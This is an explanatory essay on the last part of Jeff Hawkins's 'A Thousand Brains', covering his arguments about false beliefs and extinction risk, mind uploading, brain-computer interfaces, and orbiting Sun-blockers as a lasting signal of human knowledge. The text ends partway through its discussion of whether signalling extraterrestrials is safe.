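# Jeff Hawkins on preserving human knowledge after humanity: Part 3 of A Thousand Brains

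## Why does Hawkins think humanity should plan for its own extinction?

In the last third of *A Thousand Brains* (2021), a book about how the brain produces intelligence, Jeff Hawkins discusses what should happen to human knowledge if humanity dies out. He thinks that extinction is almost certain eventually, and that what people have learned about the universe is the most important thing about them. He also thinks people can take steps now so that some other intelligent being might one day find that knowledge. He calls these steps an estate plan for humanity.

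Hawkins came to neuroscience from engineering. In his first job, at Intel, he read a 1979 essay in which Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, complained that brain scientists had collected many facts but had no framework to put them in. MIT's AI laboratory turned Hawkins down, and in 1986 he began a neuroscience PhD at Berkeley. Nobody there was working on the kind of overall theory he wanted to pursue, and after two years of reading in the libraries he went back to industry. He founded Palm Computing in 1992 and designed some of the first handheld computers, including the PalmPilot. In 2002 he set up an institute for brain theory, and three years later he co-founded Numenta, a research company that studies the neocortex.

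Part 3 of the book, "Human Intelligence", consists of chapters 12 to 16. In chapters 12 and 13, Hawkins argues that humanity is threatened by people's false beliefs and by inherited impulses that modern technology makes dangerous. He rejects uploading minds to computers as a solution in chapter 14, then looks for ways to make knowledge outlast humanity in chapters 15 and 16. Reviews of the book differed on these ideas. *Publishers Weekly* called the proposal that machines should preserve knowledge the "most daring" section, and Tali Sharot wrote in *The New York Times* (2021) that ideas such as the estate plan for humanity kept the reader engaged. Jorge Arango was less enthusiastic in his reading notes (2025), where he rated Part 1 the most informative and described Part 3 as speculative advocacy. The *South China Morning Post* remarked that Hawkins only skirts the philosophical questions.

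### Models, drives and false beliefs

This argument depends on very little of Hawkins's brain theory. The neocortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain and makes up about 70 percent of the human brain's volume. Hawkins holds that it is the organ of intelligence and that it learns a model of the world. Knowing what a bicycle is, for instance, means having a model of its parts, their arrangement and how they move together. A person can use such a model to predict and plan. Hawkins calls the rest of the brain the old brain, which runs the body and supplies emotions, drives and basic behaviours. In his running example, the neocortex holds the knowledge that cake is unhealthy, but the person usually eats a slice anyway.

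Hawkins defines a person's knowledge as the model of the world in their neocortex, and humanity's knowledge as the sum of what individuals have learned.

A model can be wrong. People who lose an arm often go on feeling it, because the parts of the neocortex that modelled the arm are still there. Normally the brain corrects its errors. The neocortex makes constant predictions, a failed prediction draws attention to whatever caused it, and the model changes. In chapter 12 Hawkins tries to explain why this repair fails for some beliefs, and by chapter 13 he has boiled the answer down to three ingredients:

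- Nobody can check the belief by direct experience, so people depend on what others tell them.
- Believers have some rationale for dismissing contrary evidence.
- Holding the belief gives people a reason to spread it, which is what he means by calling it viral.

The belief that vaccines cause autism is one example. Parents can't tell from their own experience whether it is true, because finding out takes a controlled study with many participants. Believers can dismiss the scientists who disagree as corrupt or ignorant. And anyone who thinks children are in danger will feel obliged to warn other parents.

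To show how far this can go, Hawkins imagines a history book full of errors that opens with instructions to the reader: ignore any evidence against the book, help fellow believers, and convert everyone else, banishing or killing those who refuse. A handful of believers is enough to start it off. Because they help one another, they also tend to raise more surviving children, so the belief and the believers' genes prosper together. (The underlying idea is Richard Dawkins's meme, a unit of culture that copies itself and evolves somewhat as a gene does. Dawkins wrote the foreword to *A Thousand Brains*.)

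This account explains reasonably well why some false beliefs last, but it is much worse at identifying which beliefs are false. Nobody directly experiences atoms or the planet Neptune, and people who accept climate science also feel bound to persuade others. Hawkins offers his own belief in universal education as an example of a viral belief. That leaves only the dismissal of contrary evidence to separate false beliefs from true ones, and one of his main examples fits that test poorly. He considers belief in an afterlife almost certainly false but concedes that no scientific study shows it to be untrue, so its holders have little contrary evidence to dismiss.

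### Old impulses with new technology

In chapter 13 Hawkins argues that this psychology threatens the whole species. Fighting over territory and grabbing resources were once successful adaptations, and when one tribe wiped out another, the damage stayed local. People have since used the neocortex to invent technologies that can alter the entire planet, and the people who control those technologies still have the old impulses. False beliefs are a second danger, because someone who acts on one can now do harm on a planetary scale.

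His main example of old-brain behaviour is population growth, which he treats as one of two factors behind climate change (the other is how much each person pollutes). The world went from three billion people in 1960 to nearly eight billion when he was writing, though he supposes almost everyone would agree that fewer would be better. He argues that genes that lead to more children spread even if the result is misery, and that people respond by improving farming, which only delays the consequences. His remedy is to make sure that every woman can control her own fertility. Contraception lets people act on the drive for sex without having children, which he sees as a way for the neocortex to get around the old brain without having to suppress its drives.

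Hawkins's examples of false beliefs are the denial that climate change is a threat, which hinders action against it, and belief in an afterlife. He considers belief in an afterlife benign on its own, but dangerous when someone also believes that the next life matters more than this one and, at the extreme, that destroying cities would help fellow believers reach it. In the past, people acting on such beliefs might have destroyed a city or two. With nuclear weapons, he argues, a few of them could start a war that leaves Earth unlivable.

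Hawkins gives no probabilities for any of this, and the afterlife case is a hypothetical that isn't based on an actual near miss. He also wavers on whether nuclear weapons and climate change are existential threats. In chapter 13 he notes that people debate the question, but in chapter 15 he lists them as two existential threats that humans have created. In "Final Thoughts", he ranks the threat from the old brain combined with false beliefs as "far greater than the presumed threat of AI" without estimating either, because he thinks machines have no drives unless somebody builds them in.

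### How much of the diagnosis holds up?

Many neuroscientists reject Hawkins's picture of the brain as a new, intelligent layer on top of an ancient, emotional core. Birds and reptiles, including crocodiles, have a closely related structure called the pallium, whose origins go back to the earliest vertebrate brains, so the neocortex is not the recent addition he describes. Birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons in these structures show no obvious difference in intelligence. Parts that he assigns to the old brain, such as the cerebellum and thalamus, also expanded greatly in humans. The thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus all work with the neocortex in language, music and other kinds of thinking.

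Some people who share his general outlook divide the brain differently. They think it contains a large learning subsystem that starts with no useful knowledge and improves with experience. This subsystem includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. A second set of circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is innate. It rewards some of the learning subsystem's thoughts and plans and penalises others, so that the learning subsystem tends towards food and allies and away from cliffs and lions. Both systems are ancient, but only the first learns from scratch.

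Most of the danger argument survives this repair. It requires only that people have innate drives which evolved in small groups without nuclear weapons, and that learning alone does not remove them. The 70/30 split by volume goes, and so does the neat sorting of bad behaviour into the old part. (Hawkins places the sources of several kinds of aggression in the amygdala, which on the repaired version belongs with the learning machinery.)

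This is a bigger problem for his idea that people could side with the new brain against the old one. If the learner gets all its motivation from innate circuits, the wish to have a small family, resist the cake or preserve human knowledge depends on those circuits just as much as the wish to eat. Hawkins partly concedes this. He compares the neocortex to a map, which has no goals of its own, and in chapter 16 he describes curiosity as an old-brain function. So by his own account, the desire to understand the world cannot come from the neocortex alone. People can still prefer knowledge to reproduction, but they are then setting some of their drives above others.

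The population argument has become outdated faster. The growth Hawkins describes did happen, but in *World Population Prospects 2024* the United Nations estimated an 80 percent chance that world population will peak within this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. The UN put the 2024 population at 8.2 billion and expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly, according to its announcement, published by Scoop as *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). Buchholz (2026) still used those figures in July 2026 in *Global population growth is slowing*. The UN projection implies average growth of about 0.4 percent a year from 2024 to the peak, compared with roughly 1.6 percent a year between 1960 and the book's publication.

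The reason is that people are having fewer children. In *Global population to peak this century*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) cites UN figures of 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below 2.1, the level at which a generation roughly replaces itself. Economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author at Northwestern University project a much earlier peak, of about 9 billion in 2056, as the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reported in August. They find that fertility is falling in poor countries as well as rich ones.

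Hawkins wrote that either population growth stops or great suffering follows. Current projections show growth stopping. This supports his remedy, but his diagnosis that the old brain is "still in charge" of family size is hard to maintain when fertility is falling across most of the world. He also wavers between claiming that the old brain drives us to have children and that it drives us to have sex. The fertility figures fit the second claim much better, because contraception lets people have sex without having children. Climate change remains a problem even if growth stops, since two billion more people are still expected and a smaller population can still pollute heavily.

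### From saving people to saving knowledge

Hawkins is nearly certain that humanity will go extinct, because in a few hundred million to a billion years a hotter, larger Sun will leave Earth hot and barren. In chapter 15 he says he is generally optimistic that people can avoid killing themselves off anytime soon, but he thinks the most likely causes of extinction over the next hundred or thousand years are human ones, such as nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered viruses or bacteria. An estate plan makes sense even if extinction is only possible, so a reader could reject chapters 12 and 13, which give a reason for urgency, and still accept the plan.

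At the start of chapter 15, Hawkins shifts his focus from intelligence to knowledge, which he considers worth preserving even without humans. His example is the dinosaurs, which lived on Earth for about 160 million years. They fought, fed and cared for their young through tens of millions of generations before most of them died out. If people hadn't dug up their remains, probably nothing in the universe would ever have known about them. Humans could die out too, and their science, art and history could be lost with them. "And being lost forever is the same as never existing," Hawkins writes, and he finds the possibility "a bit unsatisfactory".

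Taken literally, this claim is extreme, and it combines three different claims. The first is that nobody will remember, which may well come true. It is the only one of the three that a record could change.

The second is that what nobody remembers did not happen, which is false. Dinosaurs walked about for all those years before anyone found a bone, and the discovery changed what people knew about the Cretaceous without changing the Cretaceous. (Hawkins seems at least tempted by the stronger idea. In "Final Thoughts" he wonders whether a thing of which there is no knowledge can be said to exist at all.)

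The third claim, that what nobody remembers did not matter, is the one Hawkins seems to care about. He allows that raising children, making art and improving a community are meaningful to people while they and their loved ones are around, but thinks this meaning fades and then vanishes if the species dies out and leaves no records. He gives no argument that it would vanish. A dinosaur's hunger mattered to the dinosaur, and it is hard to see how that could depend on whether anyone later finds its fossils. The principle would also undermine his own plan, because no archive lasts forever. If permanent loss erases meaning, a record that survives for a hundred million years only delays the erasure.

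He doesn't need the principle, though, because the comparison with a will supports a more modest case. Hawkins points out that estate planning benefits the future and not the planner, that people who do it often gain a sense of purpose or legacy anyway, and that they have to do it before they are on their deathbed. In *Estate Planning for Humanity*, the version of the chapter he adapted for the magazine *Noema*, he adds that such a plan would keep people more aware of the threats they face and lead more of them to think about long-term consequences. All of these points can be true even if forgotten lives matter completely. The comparison is weakest on heirs, because someone who writes a will usually knows who their heirs are, whereas humanity's may never exist.

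Hawkins imagines two kinds of non-human intelligence that could inherit human knowledge. The first is a later intelligent species on Earth. Small animals survived the asteroid thought to have killed the dinosaurs, and some of their descendants became people. In what he calls the Planet of the Apes scenario, something similar happens again, and a new intelligent species appears perhaps fifty million years after humans are gone. The second is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, now or in the far future.

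Hawkins expects both audiences to value knowing that humans existed, just as people today would value learning that anyone else had. They might also want human science, which could be ahead of their own, and an account of what went wrong. He suggests that people would take climate change on Earth more seriously if astronomers learned that beings on distant planets had died out by changing their own climate. He thinks the extraterrestrial audience is more meaningful in the short term, partly because working out how to leave a lasting signal would also show astronomers what signals to look for from earlier civilizations.

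## Would uploading minds or merging them with computers help?

Humanity would have less need for a plan to preserve its knowledge after it is gone if computers could save it from extinction. In chapter 14, Hawkins considers two ways they might do so. Uploading means recording a brain in full detail and simulating it on a computer. Merging means connecting a living brain to a computer so that information passes both ways. He isn't optimistic about either, because he thinks that people who uploaded themselves wouldn't like the result and that merging will succeed only for limited purposes.

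### What an upload requires

Hawkins argues that uploading a mind would require copying the whole brain, even though he thinks intelligence happens in the neocortex. Many day-to-day memories form in the hippocampal complex, so the copy would need that too. A copied neocortex would also still contain a model of every part of a body it no longer had. People can feel debilitating pain in a single missing limb, so an upload without a body might hurt everywhere. Leaving out other parts of the brain would cause similar trouble.

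An upload also has to include a simulated body. Your brain learned to speak with your lungs and larynx and to see with your eyes, and it can't carry on as before without them. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* quotes a Georgia Tech psychologist who agrees that an upload would need simulated senses. He fully expects uploading to happen one day but thinks researchers are "nowhere close".

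Hawkins estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and several hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Uploading a mind would require scanning the location and structure of every one. He sees no theoretical reason why this couldn't work, but thinks it may always be too difficult. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* episode (2021), he said it wouldn't happen in a hundred years, though maybe in a thousand.

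So far, researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the work on five species:

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | Roughly half the nervous system | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
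| Fruit fly | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands | Predict the circuits behind feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, checking still under way | About 80 percent of the brain | Mostly cover single circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million, or 1 percent of the brain | Proof of concept |
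| Human | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain | Very small samples, in clinical settings | Simplified tests near human scale |

In the human sample, researchers have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

Some of the obstacles are shrinking. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and probably more, because mammalian neurons are large and hard to trace. Hawkins wrote that the data for one brain would greatly exceed the capacity of current computers, but storage now looks like less of a barrier. A human brain scan would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and recent methods have compressed such images by a factor of up to 128. If that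 worked for a whole brain, the scan would fit on 500,000 to 750,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which a rich company could buy.

Finding out what the wiring does is much harder than mapping it. The maps usually lack the molecular details that set the strength of a synapse, and nobody can yet work out a circuit's behaviour from its structure alone. Recording the living brain would help, but no method captures every electrical spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult.

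Neuroscientists also disagree about what a scan has to capture. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in *What are memories made of?*. While 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, they reached no consensus on which specific features matter or at what scale. If fine molecular structure also matters, even a perfect wiring diagram would leave out part of the person.

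A convincing imitation of someone is far easier to make than an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation, in their sense, has to reproduce the internal processes that cause the person's behaviour, so it would either find the real memory or report that there wasn't one.

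### A fork in the road

Hawkins's main objection applies even if engineers solve all of this. He has no doubt that the simulated brain would be conscious, but he asks whether you would want one.

Suppose you have hours to live. You flip a switch to start a brain scan, your mind goes blank, and a few minutes later you wake up in a computer, healthy and with your memories intact. This sounds like survival. Now suppose the scanner leaves your brain unharmed. You flip the switch and feel nothing, and then a computer announces that it is alive. It says it no longer needs its old body and would like someone to dispose of that body, but you are still in it and don't want to die.

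Letting the original die naturally avoids a killing, but until then the two have different experiences and grow apart. They might disagree about politics, and the original might regret making the copy. Hawkins adds that people would feel pressure to upload early. If the copy can only be as sharp as the brain it came from, you should upload at your mental peak, perhaps at 35, and by waiting you risk dying in an accident first. He doubts that a 35-year-old would feel comfortable committing suicide once the copy existed, or would feel immortal while ageing and watching the copy live its own life. If the copy then makes three more, there are four of you in computers and one in a body, and he asks which of the four is the immortal one. He concludes that copying yourself is "a fork in the road, not an extension of it", and compares it to having children, who also start from you and become separate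 people.

That seems right when the original lives on. It is less clear for the deathbed upload, where only one person is left at the end. To cover that case, Hawkins needs the further premise that if the copy isn't you when you survive the scan, it isn't you when you die either. The philosopher David Chalmers states this argument explicitly in his analysis of uploading. The premise is plausible, because the computer contains exactly the same thing in both cases, and it would be odd if the death of a body in another room turned the copy into you. The deathbed case is also closer to real research, since researchers make wiring maps by slicing up dead brains.

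Whether the premise holds depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and Hawkins doesn't commit himself to a theory of that. The main options give different answers:

- **A person is a particular body or brain.** The copy is always someone else. Hawkins's conclusion follows, but he doesn't need the fork to reach it.
- **A person continues as whoever best carries on their memories and character.** The deathbed patient survives in the computer, while the 35-year-old stays in the biological body. The objection then works only against people who upload early.
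- **A person is an abstract pattern.** All four copies are you, just as every copy of a novel is the same novel. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are like this, and that the leading theories of personal identity assume they aren't.

The fork objection works only if a person is one particular thing that can't be in two places, and if what happens to the original makes no difference to who the copy is. Many philosophers would accept the first claim, but the second is more contested.

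One can also accept everything Hawkins says about identity and still reject his conclusion. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1987) describes the Branch-Line Case, in which a scanner makes a replica of him without destroying his body. He then learns that he is about to die. The replica tells him not to worry, because it will look after his children and write the book he has planned. Parfit thinks the replica is someone else, but that this matters much less than people think. In his view, the important thing is that someone continues his memories, intentions and character, so he should regard his prospect as "about as good as ordinary survival".

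Many people find this hard to believe. *The Tale Parfit Tells* (Read, 2015) challenges it using *The Prestige*, Christopher Priest's novel and the film based on it. In the film, a magician's machine duplicates him at each performance, and one of the two men drowns under the stage. Hawkins relies on a similar reaction when he asks how the 35-year-old would feel. That reaction is good evidence about whether people would want to upload, but weaker evidence about whether they would be right to refuse, especially since Hawkins says in the same chapter that the old brain is programmed to fear death.

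Gradual uploading is a bigger problem for the fork argument, and Hawkins doesn't discuss it. In a gradual upload, surgeons replace small parts of a living brain, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same job. If they replaced 1 percent a month, nothing biological would be left after 100 months, but there would never have been two people, and it would be hard to name a month in which the patient died. Chalmers thinks a person would survive this. He is less sure about destructive uploading, which, in IEET's summary, involves freezing the brain, analysing it layer by layer and building a working model from the results.

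Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that the two methods are equivalent with respect to personal identity, so anyone who accepts gradual replacement should also accept scanning and copying. Other philosophers agree that the methods are parallel but conclude that a person might survive neither. Hawkins could take that view too, but he would need an argument about what brains are made of, because gradual replacement never leaves an original and a copy existing side by side.

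### What an upload would still save

Hawkins ends the chapter by saying that neither uploading minds nor merging them with computers addresses the existential risks facing humanity. This conflicts with his introduction to uploading, where he wrote that an uploaded person could live in a computer far from Earth and wouldn't die if Earth became uninhabitable. Even if the upload is only a copy, something with a human mind would survive the disaster.

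Hawkins may mean that uploading does nothing to prevent the disaster, which is true. His premises also support a better argument than the one he gives. If an upload has to include the whole brain, it keeps the old brain's drives and the person's false beliefs, so a society of uploads would inherit the psychology he blames for the danger. It would also need power, spare parts and someone to do the repairs. These serious problems make uploading an unreliable safeguard against extinction, but it is still relevant.

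The fork objection also matters much less if the goal is to preserve knowledge. A faithful copy would have the person's whole model of the world, which is what Hawkins means by knowledge, whether or not it was the same person. His comparison with children helps the case for uploading, because children learn only some of what their parents know. Hawkins thinks that children who received all their parents' memories would be miserable. He may be right, but they would preserve more of their parents' knowledge.

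A better reason to leave uploading out of humanity's estate plan is that it is a very inefficient way to store knowledge. One upload preserves only what one person knew. Much of what everyone else has learned is already in writing, which is much easier to copy. Uploads would mainly add what people know but have never written down, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognise a friend's walk.

### Merging with a computer

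Merging already works in a modest form. Hawkins notes that a few hundred electrodes, or even a few dozen, can let a paralysed person control the basic movements of a robot arm. The best-known example since his book came out is Noland Arbaugh, who according to Vance's *The Merge* was the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The device has 1,024 electrodes and lets Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, move a cursor by thinking.

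Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by November 2026. That month the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which gathers evidence to support selling a device. People with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible. One earlier participant with ALS could already type using only brain signals. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that, in a separate Neuralink trial, an implant turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice the patient had before falling ill.

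Some people want much more than this. They imagine millions or billions of connections, through which a person could search the internet as easily as their own memory. They also hope that merging would keep humans from being left behind by superintelligent AI. Hawkins doesn't believe in that threat, because he thinks machines won't suddenly escape human control, but he has other doubts about merging.

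On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins argued that understanding the neurons would be harder than the surgery. A computer that truly shared your thinking would need information about which kinds of neurons it was connected to, what they were doing and how their timing worked. Fridman thought instead that the hard part was getting a clean signal, and that machine learning could handle the rest. The trials give Fridman some support, since software now decodes both intended movement and imagined speech. But these are narrow tasks, and Hawkins had already granted that decoding a few hundred signals is easy. Nobody has tried it with a billion signals, about a million times the number of electrodes in Arbaugh's implant.

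Hawkins also asked why anyone would bother merging with a computer when they could build a very intelligent machine and talk to it, without surgery and without burdening it with their brain. This seems to me the strongest point against merging as a defence against AI.

A person connected to a faster computer still thinks at the speed of neurons, so the brain would either slow the computer down or have no part in its decisions.

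Hawkins takes smaller enhancements seriously. He imagines using a virus to label individual neurons with short pieces of DNA that work like barcodes, then activating each neuron with radio waves addressed to its code. Only the labeling is possible today. If the activation worked too, doctors could control millions of neurons without implants. They might restore sight to people whose eyes don't work, or let someone see ultraviolet light.

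Merge Labs is one of several companies now pursuing related ideas. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it in a personal capacity, and its long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence", according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* reported that the company plans to interact with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to carry the data by ultrasound. This is fairly close to Hawkins's speculation, but uses sound instead of radio. The company has $252 million but is still doing early research, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*.

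Other companies have less money. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'The pieces are finally in place'*, that Bridge Neurotech had raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. Subsense is working on nanoparticles that people would snort. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil had become an adviser to the company.

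*Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from the startup Aleph, presents a detailed 3D image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull. Aleph's researchers argue that a general-purpose interface has to cover much more of the brain than electrodes can, since 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of it. Their method could in principle record a million separate points, but the brain has 100 billion neurons, so each point would cover about 100,000 of them. The signal also comes from blood flow, which only indirectly reflects neural activity. Such recordings might be enough to tell roughly what someone is looking at, but they fall far short of the cell-by-cell knowledge that Hawkins thinks a full merger would require.

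Hawkins's forecast that we will build useful devices but not completely merge brains with computers therefore still fits the evidence well. Even with better engineering, merging couldn't carry anyone's knowledge past the end of humanity, because the merged person would still have a biological brain and body that will decay and die.

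## Could a signal or an archive outlast humanity and be found?

Hawkins's estate plan relies on objects that would outlast their makers. He proposes a signal visible from other stars and an archive in orbit around the Sun. He begins his case for the signal by describing a party.

### Guests who miss each other

Fifty people come to a six-hour evening party, each arriving at a random time. If everyone stays for one minute, most guests find the room empty and conclude that nobody else came. If everyone stays for an hour, a new arrival finds about eight people there.

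Hawkins supposes that the Milky Way has been able to support intelligent life for about 10 billion years and that humans will last 10,000 years as a technological species. That is a millionth of the time, or about a fiftieth of a second at the six-hour party. If N species arise at random times over T years and each lasts L years, the expected number alive at any moment is N × L / T. For 50,000 species that each last 10,000 years, this is 0.05, so humanity would have about a 5 percent chance of sharing the galaxy with another technological species. If each species left a signal that lasted a million years, about five signals would be running at once.

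The result depends heavily on N. Hawkins also says that intelligent life might have arisen millions of times, and a million species would give humanity one contemporary on average. He has little evidence for these numbers. The book says that about 40 billion planets in the galaxy could support life, while his *Noema* version says 300 million and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. The calculation also assumes that species arise evenly over the 10 billion years. If conditions became suitable for technology only recently, species would overlap more.

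His general point about duration is sound, though. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) simulated signs of technology across the galaxy and found that only the longest-lasting ones were likely to be detected. They also point out that a sign can last far longer than whoever made it. But *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) argues that long-lasting signals may be rare because they use more energy. A signal that needed no power once built would largely avoid this problem.

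### Blocking the Sun

Hawkins doesn't think existing methods would work. The Pioneer and Voyager probes carry messages from Earth, but they would need tens of thousands of years to reach another star and are so small that probably nobody will ever find them. Radio transmitters need power and repairs, and he doubts that one would run for even a hundred years unattended. Ordinary broadcasts are also very weak. He says millions of planets could have transmitters and search programmes just like ours without any of them detecting anything.

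Hawkins wants a signal that, like a star, would last for billions of years without help, but that only an intelligent being could have started. He suggests Sun blockers, objects that would orbit the Sun and dim its light in a pattern that nature would not produce. Astronomers already find planets by looking for transits, the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it.

In his foreword, Richard Dawkins calls this a cosmic tombstone. He says it made him echo T. H. Huxley's reaction to Darwin: "How extremely stupid of me not to have thought of that." He also likes that the gaps between dips in sunlight would carry the message, much as gaps between spikes do in a neuron.

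Luc Arnold, an astronomer at the Haute-Provence Observatory in France, had thought of it sixteen years before the book came out. In *Transit Lightcurve Signatures of Artificial Objects*, he simulated the transits of a triangle, a pair of screens and a louvre with six slats. Each dimmed the star differently from a round planet, although some could pass for a planet with rings. He thought several objects crossing the star in groups that followed the prime numbers would make a clearer signal. In *Transmitting signals over interstellar distances* (2013), he added that such a signal might be a trace deliberately left by a dead civilization. Leaving such a trace is essentially Hawkins's purpose.

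An object passing in front of the Sun blocks a fraction of its light roughly equal to the square of the ratio of their radii. For an Earth-sized disc this is (6,371 / 696,000)², or about 84 parts per million. Arnold put the precision of the Kepler space telescope at about 100 parts per million for an hour's observation, which improves to about 30 when averaged over a ten-hour transit. A distant telescope like Kepler could therefore just about detect the disc but couldn't make out its shape, so the pattern would have to be in the timing of the dimming.

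Direction is a bigger problem, because observers see a transit only if the disc passes directly between them and the Sun. For one orbit at Earth's distance, that happens in about 0.5 percent of the sky. Arnold estimates that this strip still contains about 50,000 stars within 1,000 light-years. But if the five signals in the party calculation each covered 0.5 percent of the sky, the expected number visible from Earth would be only 0.025.

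A signal visible from every direction needs objects on many orbits at different tilts. Lacki (2025) calculates in *Ground to Dust* that a builder would need at least 340 objects at Earth's distance from the Sun to give each observer one dip per year. To show groups of two, three, five and seven dips, each orbit would need 17 discs, or nearly 5,800 in total.

### Could we build it, and would it last?

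Hawkins writes that "we already possess the means to build such a Sun-blocker system", but Dawkins correctly says in the book's foreword that it is "beyond us today".

Arnold (2005), in *On artificial transits feasibility and SETI*, calculated the iron and energy needed to make one disc. An iron sheet 12,000 km across and a thousandth of a millimetre thick would weigh about a billion tonnes, roughly the world's steel output in 2004. Melting the iron would take about as much energy as the world uses in three days. People already handle iron and energy in these quantities, but nobody knows how to make such a sheet in space, and Arnold called it out of reach of current technology. The closest example he gave was a 20-metre membrane that Russia unfolded in orbit in 1993, and the disc would have 360 billion times its area.

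Such a thin disc would also be hard to keep in place. Sunlight would push on it about a tenth as hard as the Sun's gravity pulls, according to a formula in Lacki's paper. Arnold wanted to use this push to steer the disc into position. Once nobody was steering, a disc that tilted could begin to drift off its orbit within a few years. Making it a millimetre thick would weaken the effect a thousandfold, but then each disc would take a thousand years of steel production.

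Hawkins expects the blockers, once built, to keep orbiting for millions of years, and a single heavy object might. Arnold notes that asteroids near Earth's orbit typically keep to their paths for 100,000 to a million years, while some orbits shared with Venus could be stable for 100 million. But the signal also requires the blockers to stay in sequence. Arnold thought a formation would probably need motors, unless it sat at one of the stable points ahead of or behind a planet. Blockers that had drifted out of sequence would still dim the Sun, but it would be much harder to tell that anyone had put them there.

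A swarm covering the whole sky has a worse problem because its orbits tilt in every direction, so the objects can collide. For 340 Earth-sized objects on random orbits at Earth's distance, Lacki finds that each would have a collision about once in a million years. Fast-moving debris from the first collisions would destroy more objects, and this cascade could grind down the swarm in about 41,000 years. Builders could arrange the orbits so that they didn't cross, but Jupiter's gravity would undo the arrangement within a few hundred thousand years.

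Moving the swarm ten times farther out would raise the collision time to about 160 million years. It would also require ten times as many objects, and each would cross the Sun only once every 32 years, so an astronomer might not see the same object cross twice in a career.

A signal lasting millions of years may be possible, but it would probably be faint and rare, or visible from very few places. Even a swarm that lasted 300,000 years would be a big improvement on a living civilization transmitting for 10,000. If 50,000 species each built a swarm, the party calculation gives an average of 1.5 signals at any time.

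### Why haven't we seen anyone else's?

If this is a good way to leave a mark, other species should have thought of it too, so Hawkins hopes astronomers will look for their signals.

Astronomers have already started looking for artificial structures that pass in front of stars. Wright, Cartier and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV*, list ten features that could distinguish such structures from planets, such as irregular timing, changing depth and very low mass. Natural causes, including rings, starspots and clouds of debris, can mimic all ten. They also recommended a closer look at one star with bizarre dips in brightness, now known as Boyajian's star. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), the cause is almost certainly dust. *Searching the SN 1987A SETI Ellipsoid with TESS* (2024) reports a search of 12 stars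 observed by the TESS space telescope, using software that flags strange patterns of dimming. None of the stars stood out.

We can conclude very little from these failures so far. Suppose a million species had each left a signal that lasted a million years and could be detected from every direction. About 100 of those signals would exist now, among more than 100 billion stars. Kepler monitored about 100,000 stars, so the chance that any of them had a signal would be about 1 in 10,000. We would also expect to find nothing if no other intelligent species had ever existed, or if they had other priorities.

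The signals may also have worn out. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) suggests that the last trace of an abandoned swarm would be microscopic grains, which starlight would blow into interstellar space. A few might settle in the Moon's soil, where they could remain recognisable for billions of years.

Hawkins would limit the search to signals that humans could make, because if we can't build something, he thinks we should assume others can't either. This seems wrong, since another species could be millions of years older than ours, and Arnold expected artificial transits to come from civilizations more advanced than we are.

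### Is it safe to announce ourselves?

SETI searches for signals from extraterrestrial intelligence. Launching Sun blockers would instead be METI, which means deliberately sending signals to extraterrestrials. Hawkins admits that many people consider this a terrible idea because they worry that more advanced beings would come and kill us, enslave us or accidentally infect us.

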